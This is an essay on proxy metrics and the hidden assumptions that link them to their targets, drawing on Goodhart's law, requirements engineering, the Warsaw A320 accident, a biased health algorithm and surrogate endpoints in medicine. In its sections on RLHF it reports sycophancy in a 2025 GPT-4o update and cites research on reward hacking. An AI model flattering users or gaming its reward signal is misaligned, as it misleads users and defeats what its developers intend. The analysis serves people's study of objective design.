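# Unstated assumptions behind proxy metrics, and how to make them explicit when designing objectives for AI

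## Targets, proxies and optimisation

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure and try to raise because they cannot measure what they want. For example, schools want educated pupils but cannot directly observe what a pupil has learned, so they set tests and work to improve the scores. AI developers do much the same when they want a chatbot to be helpful and count how often users press a thumbs-up button under its answers.

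The *target* is what the designer wants, such as education or helpfulness, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that somebody optimises instead, such as a test score or a thumbs-up.

A proxy tracks its target only while certain conditions hold. Test scores, for example, are a fair guide to learning when teachers teach the whole subject. Around 1970, a school programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, paid outside contractors by how much their pupils' scores rose. An evaluator then found that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The scores still showed how many of those items a child could answer, but they were no longer good evidence of wider learning.

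*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on when maximising a simplified measure does harm, describes several ways that proxies differ from their targets. Some proxies cover only part of what the target depends on. A step count, for example, captures one contributor to health and omits the rest. Others cover everything relevant but weigh it crudely, as when someone adds up two good things in equal parts because nobody knows how much each one matters. Still others are a different quantity altogether, which people use because they believe it rises and falls with the target. The thumbs-up is a proxy of this last kind, since pressing a button tends to accompany being helped but is not part of it.

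### How training raises a proxy

To optimise is to search for whatever scores higher. In machine learning the search is usually over *policies*, the rules by which a system turns a situation into an action. A language model's policy turns a prompt into a reply. A *reward* is a number that the training process attaches to an action, such as one for a program that runs and zero for one that crashes. *Reinforcement learning* is training that changes the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the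 resulting model.

People cannot read and rate every reply that a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements, and use its output as the proxy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices under the rule

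P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that people should pick reply A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the choices enter the formula. If a rater picked a reply because it was right, and another rater picked one because it was pleasant, the two choices count alike.

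The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the method's reward signal "at best a proxy objective". RLHF is now one of several training stages. A newer stage takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This removes the human rater, but the reward is still a proxy wherever the developer wants more than the check covers.

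*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a search or training process pushes the proxy up. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling: the model writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the top score. Raising n raises the pressure. To compare this with reinforcement learning, which has no n, OpenAI uses a quantity called the KL divergence in a post on the mathematics of proxy objectives from the years of GPT-3. It expresses how far the outputs have moved from what the model would have produced without any selection. If the selection lets through only answers of a kind that the model writes once in a thousand tries, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, in units that mathematicians call nats. For best-of-n it works out at

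ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 0.6 nats for four samples and 3.2 for sixty-four. The growth is slow. In OpenAI's work on summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per question to get that far.

### Why designers use proxies

There is usually no alternative to using a proxy, although the literature on proxies is mostly about their failures. Decisions almost always rest on incomplete information, whether a person, an animal or a machine makes them, as the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza explains in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). AI systems are even more constrained, because training them requires an objective function, a formula that a computer can evaluate for every input, and people often cannot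 express a complex human goal in that form. The objective function is then, as Braganza says, a proxy by definition.

Designers also use proxies because the real target can be slow to measure. OpenAI would have liked to train its models directly on objectives such as factual accuracy, but a person has to check each claim carefully, while a reward model returns a score at once. Size can also make proxies necessary. Davies, a writer on finance and management, argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that once an organisation is too large for one manager to hold in mind, somebody has to take measurements and act on them, and that opposing all numerical targets comes close to opposing all feedback.

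Proxies often work well, too. When OpenAI had its web-browsing model WebGPT write four answers and keep the one that the reward model scored highest, people significantly preferred the results to single answers. Lambert illustrates what post-training as a whole can achieve without anyone writing a formula for a good answer. He prompts a large model fresh from pretraining (the stage in which it learns to continue text from the internet) with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has been through RLHF and related training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

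Davies adds that whoever sets a target should aim at the thing they care about, even if a related quantity is much easier to measure. He gives the example of a thermostat, which measures the same temperature it controls and whose reading stays reliable when the thermostat acts on it. Similarly, anyone trying to eliminate smallpox can safely count smallpox infections. But this advice presupposes that a direct measure exists, and no one has found one for education or helpfulness. Adding more proxies helps somewhat, since a second measure can reveal damage caused by pursuing the first, but it also takes time and staff. Braganza recalls his father, who worked in a hospital, watching the share of administrators grow as the paperwork multiplied.

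### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about failing proxies came from British monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation would mean that interest rates alone could control the money supply. It lifted the limits in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits.

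Goodhart turned the experience into a half-joking remark in a conference paper of 1975. "Any observed statistical regularity", he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The version that most people know is later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. (Her "target" is the number that people aim at, which in the terms used here is the proxy.)

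The popular version replaces "statistical regularity" with "measure", which puts the fault in the measure itself. Davies rightly complains that a good deal was lost in this change. A regularity is a relation between two things, and it can break down while both remain measurable. In Britain, the Bank could still count deposits and incomes after the relation between them had gone.

Neither version identifies what changed. Goodhart thought that once the limits were gone, banks began to compete for large deposits by paying interest close to market rates. At times they paid so much that a well-placed customer could arguably borrow from one bank and deposit the money in another at a profit. Deposits grew far faster than incomes could explain. His critics blamed loose monetary policy, but on his account the old relation had depended on banks not bidding hard for deposits, which was true in 1970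 but no longer true by 1973. The relation for narrow money, which excluded interest-bearing deposits, stayed stable over the same years.

An official who knew about the deposits could have watched the rates that banks were offering, rather than just expecting trouble somewhere because of Goodhart's law. The law is that proxies fail under pressure. It doesn't identify the fact whose change made them fail, which is the subject here.

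Researchers in other fields made similar observations in the same decade. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The Lucas critique, from the economist Robert Lucas, holds that relations estimated under one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Researchers have since sorted Goodhart's law into four variants and proved theorems about when maximising a proxy must harm the target.

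### Three errors that look alike

When using a measure leads to bad results, people tend to say that "the metric was wrong". That phrase covers three separate errors, and fixing one does not help with the others.

A designer may choose the wrong target. Suppose an education ministry wants its pupils to be fast at mental arithmetic when they need statistics. Even if the examination measures speed accurately and the lessons make pupils faster, they will leave school without the statistics they need. No change to the examination will help, because the ministry got what it wanted.

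Inaccurate measurement is a fault in the instrument. An exam, for example, is inaccurate when examiners mark inconsistently, or when it has so few questions that luck decides many of the grades. Second markers and longer exams reduce the error, and statisticians have good methods for estimating how much remains.

The remaining error is to choose the right target and measure the proxy accurately, but rely on a false assumption that links them. In Texarkana the schools wanted children to learn. The programme went wrong because it assumed that a child who could answer the test items had learned the subject. This stopped being true once the contractors taught the items, and even flawless marking would not have fixed it.

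With a reward model, it can be hard to tell a bad measurement from a false link. The network predicts what raters would choose, and the developer hopes that raters choose what is helpful. The measurement is bad if the network predicts the raters poorly, but if the raters like flattery, the link is false even when the predictions are perfect. OpenAI's post on proxy objectives separates the two problems. It measures how far optimising a reward model's score moves a system away from what people prefer, and explicitly sets aside the problem that those preferences may miss what matters.

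*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. For each of a set of prompts that carried a bias, the researchers sampled 64 replies that went along with the bias and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The scores alone don't show whether the reward models misjudged raters who preferred correction or whether the raters preferred agreement. More comparisons from the same raters should help in the first case, but would reinforce the preference for agreement in the second.

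In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after training that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The mistake was to assume that a reply that pleases someone in the moment also serves them. The target was not the problem, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. There is also no sign that the company miscounted the ratings, and the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

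OpenAI's later, fuller account named more causes. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still considered the ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

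## The assumption that joins a proxy to its target

The Texarkana schools, the Bank of England and OpenAI each relied on an assumption about the world that turned out to be false or stopped being true. Software engineers have the same problem with machines that act on the physical world, and in the 1990s some of them developed a way to write such assumptions down. Their field, requirements engineering, studies what a system is for and what must be true for it to serve that purpose.

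### The world and the machine

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed the framework in a series of papers beginning in 1992. In Zave's account, requirements concern only the environment, even though a requirements document is usually about a piece of software.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift whose passengers want the car to stop level with their floor. The control computer can't detect the car's position directly. It can only switch a motor on and off and register whether a sensor in the shaft is on. It can still stop the car in the right place because the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch from the floor. If an engineer later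 fitted new winding gear and the car travelled only 4 inches after the motor stopped, the same program, still working perfectly, would leave passengers with a step of more than 4 inches.

Jackson calls the programmed computer the *machine* and the part of the world that it is meant to affect the *environment*. A *requirement* is a condition that people want to hold in the environment, such as the car stopping level with the floor. A *specification* is a condition on the events that the machine shares with the environment, here the sensor and the motor switch, and the machine can satisfy it unaided. The Belgian computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the relation between them as

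{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req.

SPEC is the specification and Req the requirement. DOM contains domain properties, such as physical laws, which hold regardless of what anyone builds. ASM contains assumptions, which are other statements about the world that might turn out false. The sign ⊨ means "entails", so if everything on the left is true, the right must be true too. The statements on the left must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory premises entail anything. An inference of this form is called a *satisfaction argument*.

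The same form gives an exact meaning to the link between a proxy and its target. Let P(x) be the proxy score of an outcome x, and T(x) the amount of the target that x delivers. A set of statements A about the world links the two if

{P(x) > P(y), A} ⊨ T(x) > T(y)

for any two outcomes x and y that the system might produce. A *linking assumption* is a statement in A that the inference cannot do without. It may come from ASM or from DOM, and nobody needs to have had it in mind.

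Jackson adds that the statements about the environment have to describe it as it will be once the machine is running, because a new system can change people's habits. In Texarkana, the link between test scores and learning had to hold after the contractors started work under payment by results, and evidence from before then could not show whether it would.

Most real proxies can't meet this definition, because a higher score usually brings more of the target only on average. Van Lamsweerde acknowledges that satisfaction arguments become much more complicated when a requirement only has to hold in some percentage of cases, and that engineers have few tools for handling such arguments. But an argument about averages still needs a specification, assumptions and a conclusion, and a false assumption can still invalidate it.

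### A handbrake that releases itself

Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The brake should come off when the driver wants to set off, and only then. No sensor can detect a wish, so the design goes through a chain of stand-ins:

- The driver wants to start if and only if the driver presses the accelerator.
- The driver presses the accelerator if and only if the engine speed rises.
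- The engine speed rises if and only if the engine sensor reads "up".
- The controller sends "off" to the brake if and only if the sensor reads "up".
- The brake comes off if and only if the controller sends "off".

The line about the controller is the specification, the only line that the software can make true. The other lines are assumptions. The designer derives the requirement from the specification by replacing each term with its equivalent. Since "up" means that the engine speed is rising, and "off" means that the brake comes off, the specification becomes "the brake comes off if and only if the engine speed rises". The designer then replaces the rising engine speed with the pressed accelerator, and the pressed accelerator with the driver's wish, and reaches the requirement without any mistake in the logic.

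On a hot day, though, a driver who is parked with the engine running may turn on the air conditioning, which raises the engine speed. The sensor correctly reads "up", the controller correctly sends "off", and the brake releases even though the driver hasn't pressed the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator still raises the engine speed, but a rise in engine speed no longer shows that anyone has pressed it.

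Van Lamsweerde suggests two kinds of repair. One is to add an exception, so that the brake stays on if the air conditioning caused the rise. This introduces a new assumption that nothing else raises the engine speed. The other is to stop using engine speed and have the driver press a button or give a spoken command. That removes the faulty link, but the designer must then assume that drivers press the button only when they want to start.

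The example also shows why such assumptions are easy to miss. Jackson advised engineers to study only the parts of the world that the problem is about, and air conditioning does not seem to be part of a problem about handbrakes. Van Lamsweerde and a colleague developed a method called obstacle analysis to search for conditions of this kind.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Textbooks on requirements often use the accident as an example of a false assumption. The most detailed account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

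The A320 slows down with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in flight would be extremely dangerous, so the aircraft's systems kept the spoilers and reversers locked until "on ground" conditions were met. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate rule based on wheel speed.

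Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked slightly to the right against an expected crosswind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted to a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that.

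The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The impact killed the captain, who was in the right-hand seat checking the other pilot's flying. A passenger knocked unconscious in the crash died in the smoke.

During those nine seconds the locking logic worked as its designers had specified. The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable and that the crew could not override the lock. The case for the reversers' safety relied on the assumption that the aircraft is on the ground if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed. An aircraft with both compressed really was on the ground, so the logic kept the reversers locked in flight. But the converse failed in Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the runway with its left leg unloaded, and the reversers stayed locked when they should have been free. This was the opposite of the handbrake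 failure, in which the brake came off when it should have stayed on.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains that when the nose wheel came down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both shock absorbers. He estimates that even if the crew had landed with the wings level, the aircraft would have had to slow down for about four seconds before the devices unlocked.

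Checking software against its specification would not have revealed any of this. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the program meets the specification and whether the specification would satisfy the stated requirement. Validation checks whether the stated requirements and facts match the real world. Engineers can in principle automate verification, but validation always involves someone's judgement of what is true. *Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on products that use machine learning, argues that engineers spend most of their effort finding implementation mistakes, although wrong assumptions seem to be the more pressing problem.

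### What caused the accident

An early press report, The Independent's *Air landing systems may be flawed*, cited preliminary findings that a design flaw was partly responsible. The commission's final report named the crew's decisions after the windshear warning as the cause, and treated the braking design and gaps in the operating manual as factors that affected their actions. In the commission's view, the crew failed to react to the tailwind shown on their instruments and could still have abandoned the landing.

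Leyman had worked on the A320's landing gear as an engineer at British Aerospace, so he had a stake in the question, but he published his figures. He calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop in the actual conditions. It would have needed 2,745 metres without the delay in braking, or 2,700 metres if its excess airspeed had been the 20 knots given in Lufthansa's manual. Either change alone would have kept it on the runway, though only just. He concluded that the crew's decisions, the design and the conditions at the airport were all causes, and that singling one out was not useful.

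Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reached a similar view using a stricter test, which counted something as a causal factor if the accident would not have happened in the most similar course of events without it. By this test, the braking logic was one factor among many, and they thought commentators who called it the main cause were probably wrong. The embankment and the runway surface also met the test, but the commission had not listed either as a cause.

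The false assumption was therefore part of the explanation, and it took a fast landing to expose it. Engineers disagreed about what sort of fault it was. In an exchange that Ladkin summarises, one safety researcher treated it as a design fault and pointed out that engineers could have changed the software or fitted a switch that closed under a lighter load. Leyman replied that unwanted behaviour does not prove a design fault, because designers have to rely on pilots to fly within the aircraft's limits.

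Popular versions of the story often get the assumption wrong. In Easterbrook's version, the reversers unlock when the wheels turn, and the mistake was assuming that wheels always turn on a runway. Van Lamsweerde also blames an assumption about turning wheels, which fails when tyres skim over standing water. *Gathering Requirements* includes the 6.3-tonne load and the 72-knot wheel speed, but describes either one as enough to unlock the reversers. The commission reported that wheel speed could unlock only the spoilers, and only if the wheels on both legs were turning. Someone who relied on the simpler versions might have tried to fix the problem by improving drainage or tyres. But with its left wheels still in the air, the aircraft would have met neither the load condition nor the wheel-speed condition even on a dry runway.

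Leyman's description of the logic also differs from the commission's. He thought both devices would unlock once one leg was on the ground with its wheels turning fast enough, and his claim that a runway without standing water would have prevented the delay depends on this. Some of the confusion may come from the operating manual, since Ladkin found ambiguities and gaps in its description of the braking systems.

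### Properties, hypotheses and expectations

Van Lamsweerde divides the statements in a satisfaction argument into three types. *Domain properties* hold because of natural laws or physical constraints. For example, engine speed rises when the air conditioning starts. A designer cannot change a domain property, but may state it wrongly or leave it out.

*Domain hypotheses* also describe the world, but they can be false. One of his examples is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. *Expectations* prescribe how people or devices outside the machine should behave, which the machine cannot enforce. In the handbrake design, drivers are expected to press the accelerator when they want to start, and the engine sensor is expected to read correctly. Meeting an expectation may require training or written procedures, which could not make a hypothesis about the weather true.

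The Warsaw assumption, that an aircraft on a runway presses down on its wheels, is a hypothesis that holds only up to a certain speed. It is easy to mistake for a domain property because it sounds like a consequence of gravity, but the wings also carry weight, and the amount depends on speed. By Leyman's calculation, the landing logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. The assumption therefore relied on an expectation that pilots would stay below that limit. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to exceed the normal approach speed by 20 knots, which left a margin of 3, but the aircraft was exceeding it by about 29 knots as it came in to land.

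Whether an expectation holds can also depend on the users. Easterbrook gives the example of a door that opens with a password. The design relies on authorised people remembering their passwords and keeping them secret. That may be a reasonable assumption in an office, but even with identical software it fails in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

### A satisfaction argument for a chatbot

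A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings can have an argument of the same form. The target is that its replies help users more. The specification is that training makes replies with a higher predicted thumbs-up rate more likely. At least four assumptions have to connect them:

- **Prediction** (a hypothesis): replies with a higher predicted rate would in fact get more thumbs-ups.
- **Reporting** (an expectation): people press the button more often for replies that they find more helpful.
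- **Coverage** (a hypothesis): the people who press the button find the same replies helpful as the people who never do.
- **Judgement** (a hypothesis): the replies that people find more helpful at the time do help them more.

The argument starts from the specification, under which training favours replies with a higher predicted thumbs-up rate. If the prediction assumption holds, these replies would get more thumbs-ups. If the reporting assumption holds, the people who press the button find them more helpful, and if the coverage assumption holds, so does everyone else. If the judgement assumption also holds, the replies help users more. In the GPT-4o episode, the judgement assumption failed most clearly. Like the air conditioning in the handbrake example, flattery raised the measured quantity in a way the argument had left out.

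All four depend on how people behave or on how well a network predicts them, so none is a domain property like the shaft mechanics the lift designer could rely on. The list is also incomplete. *Gathering Requirements* points out that a shop that ranks products by customer reviews also assumes that the reviews are honest, that old reviews still reflect what customers like, and that the ranking does not itself determine which products people buy and review.

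A false expectation can also damage training data. The same chapter describes a smartwatch that detects falls. An embarrassed wearer may report that no fall happened, and a later version of the model may then learn from a real fall labelled as a false alarm.

An engineer can read the rule in the handbrake's controller, but nobody wrote the rule that a trained model follows. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies Jackson and Zave's formula to learned systems and finds that both the specification and the assumptions are often only implicit in the data. In its example, a car is meant to brake for pedestrians, and one assumption is that the pedestrians are visible. In simulation, the car failed to brake in some scenes with children, who look small to the camera, and in some with bad weather. The argument for the chatbot also depends on the model behaving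 on new prompts as it did in training. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which extends the framework to language-model agents, recommends checking afterwards whether an action had the intended effect.

Mathematics can address some of this uncertainty. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace the single training objective with a collection of specific requirements, each capturing one aspect of what the designers intend. They establish how much independent evaluation it takes to show that a system meets these requirements. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture the intention remains an open problem, which for the chatbot means justifying the judgement assumption.

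### A proxy that merely happens to work

Suppose a company notices in its records that longer replies tend to be more helpful. It rewards length, and the replies improve, but nobody knows why. This proxy does not obviously rest on any assumption, since nobody made an argument for it.

The company doesn't need a linking assumption to report what has already happened, because it looked at the replies and they were better. But it will also use the proxy for replies that nobody has checked, and there it relies on the relation between proxy and target continuing to hold. That is a claim about the world that could be false, so it fits the definition of a linking assumption.

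One objection to this answer is that any proxy passes the test if the designer may simply add the premise "a higher score means more of the target". Even rewarding replies for containing the letter q would then have a valid satisfaction argument. By this definition, every proxy would rest on an assumption, but we would learn nothing useful about any of them.

In his version of the formula, Jackson insists that the relation is an entailment, not an implication. In an entailment, the requirement follows from the description of the environment and the machine's specification, with no further knowledge of the environment. An implication would mean only that the requirement is satisfied if the environment is as described and the machine meets its specification. That would be another claim about the environment, and it might be true by luck. The premise "longer replies are more helpful" makes the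 argument valid, but only by adding the unexplained claim to the description.

So the lucky proxy assumes only that an observed regularity will continue, and Goodhart warned about relying on such regularities. The designer's job is to replace that assumption with statements that someone can check separately. For example, the company might find that its longer replies include worked steps that the shorter ones leave out, and that users need those steps. These findings would explain why reply length has worked as a proxy, and suggest that it will stop working when the model starts to add length without adding steps.

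A long record of success is no substitute for working out when the assumption fails. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had completed 6,721 flight cycles, according to the Warsaw commission, and its spoilers had presumably extended correctly on the earlier ones. Leyman found the 23-knot limit by calculating how much weight the wings would carry at each speed.

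## The kinds of assumption that proxies rest on

The Warsaw landing and the Texarkana tests both went wrong because of a false assumption, but the assumptions were of different kinds. The landing logic was sound at ordinary speeds and failed at an unusually high one. In Texarkana, people whose pay depended on the scores tried to raise the scores directly. A calculation like Leyman's would not have predicted the problem in Texarkana, and a rule against cheating would not have prevented the one in Warsaw. Linking assumptions fall into at least seven kinds, and each needs its own test.

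| Name | What the designer assumes | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | The number means the same for everyone | Do people with equal scores have equal amounts of the target, whichever group they belong to? |
| Range | The relation holds at extreme values | Has anyone checked it at scores as high as optimisation will reach? |
| Causation | Moving the proxy moves the target | When somebody raised the proxy by this method before, did the target rise too? |
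| Background | What the proxy leaves out stays as it was | What else does the target depend on, and could a higher score make it worse? |
| Integrity | Nobody works on the number itself | Could anyone change the reading without changing what it measures, and would they gain by it? |
| Stable meaning | The target keeps its meaning in new situations | Would the people who set the target agree on what counts as meeting it there? |
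| Faithful training | Training yields a system that pursues the stated objective | Does the system still pursue it when the cues that went with it in training are gone? |

### The number means the same for everyone

In the 2010s many American health systems ran care management programmes, which gave patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses. Places were scarce, so the health systems used commercial algorithms to find the patients who most needed a place. Because need is hard to measure, the developers usually predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

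Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these products. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care later cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care cost $4,995.

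However, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients' blood pressure readings and laboratory results were also worse. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty kept some Black patients from getting care, for example because they lacked transport or could not leave work, and that distrust of doctors and bias among doctors also contributed. Cost therefore understated Black patients' need.

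The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the problem was the choice to predict cost. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, to predict total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Each also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so accuracy alone gave little reason to choose one over another. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the algorithm that predicted total costs, and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic conditions.

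*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. A count of chronic conditions is also only a proxy, since patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed. The programme also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the extra care, which no choice of label could guarantee.

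Checking for uniformity doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compares how well a label can be learned for different groups. When its developers tried it on the health-cost case, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased label.

### The relation holds at extreme values

An optimiser searches for the highest score available, so it ends up among values that were rare when somebody first compared the proxy with the target. A high score can mislead there even if the relation has not changed at all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from the simplest possible case, in which the proxy is the target plus random noise. If the two are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the best estimate of the target is

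score × (variance of target) / (variance of target + variance of noise).

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a score of 4 predicts a target of only 2, and the other 2 is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart, and it affects every inexact measure. It is fairly benign because a score of 6 still predicts more of the target than a score of 4. Someone choosing between candidates should still pick the higher score, but expect a target value below it. This result depends on the noise following a bell curve, and later theorems show how much worse the outcome can be when extreme errors are more common.

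*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious, because the relation between the proxy and the goal is different at high values. Sometimes the designer has fitted too simple a formula. Suppose that adding x paragraphs to a chatbot's reply changes its usefulness by x − x²/20. The gain peaks at 5 points with ten added paragraphs and falls back to zero with twenty. A developer who has seen only one or two added paragraphs measures gains of 0.95 and 1.8, and concludes that each paragraph is worth almost a full point.

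In other cases, a different process takes over. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. The Warsaw landing logic is another example, since it worked only up to a certain speed.

Reward models can also stop tracking quality when the outputs they score change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how high reward accompanies real quality early in training. Later, the model produces outputs unlike those behind the reward model's judgements, and superficial signs of quality start to dominate the score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work that counts a proxy as correlated with the true reward if the two correlate in the situations that some existing policy visits. In other situations, they may differ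 by any amount. A developer who reports a correlation of 0.9 on the current model's behaviour has therefore not shown how well the proxy tracks the true reward on behaviour that the current model never produces.

### Moving the proxy moves the target

Medical researchers have worried about this assumption for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take many years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks. They then have to assume that a treatment which improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome.

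In the best-known failure, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so there was little doubt that the treatment would reduce the proxy, the number of extra beats.

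The organisers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many people taking them were dying. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people in the treated group and 16 in the placebo group. When the final figures appeared, the organisers still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

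In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal criterion for a good surrogate. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, it requires

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate, also knowing whether they took the drug should not improve our prediction of their outcome. Heartbeat fails this criterion for a drug that calms it but poisons the patient, because treated patients do worse than untreated patients with the same heartbeat. Checking the criterion requires data on both the surrogate and the outcome, but researchers use surrogates to avoid collecting outcome data.

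Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* that neither Prentice's criterion nor its main successors rule out the *surrogate paradox*. This paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, but the treatment still harms patients on average. Their invented example is modelled on the heart drugs. In a group of 1,000 patients, survival would depend on a steady heartbeat for 300, while the other 700 would nearly always survive with or without one.

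| | 300 who need a steady heartbeat | 700 who hardly need one | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady heartbeat without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Steady heartbeat with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Alive without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Alive with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

Of the 1,000 people, 622 more have a steady heartbeat with the drug than without it. If all of them had a steady heartbeat, 301 more would survive than if none did. Multiplying the two effects (0.622 × 0.301) suggests that the drug should save about 187 lives, but 49 more people die with it than without it. In this example, the drug acts only through the heartbeat. It does harm because it steadies the hearts of people who gain almost nothing from a steady heartbeat and unsettles the hearts of some who depend on one.

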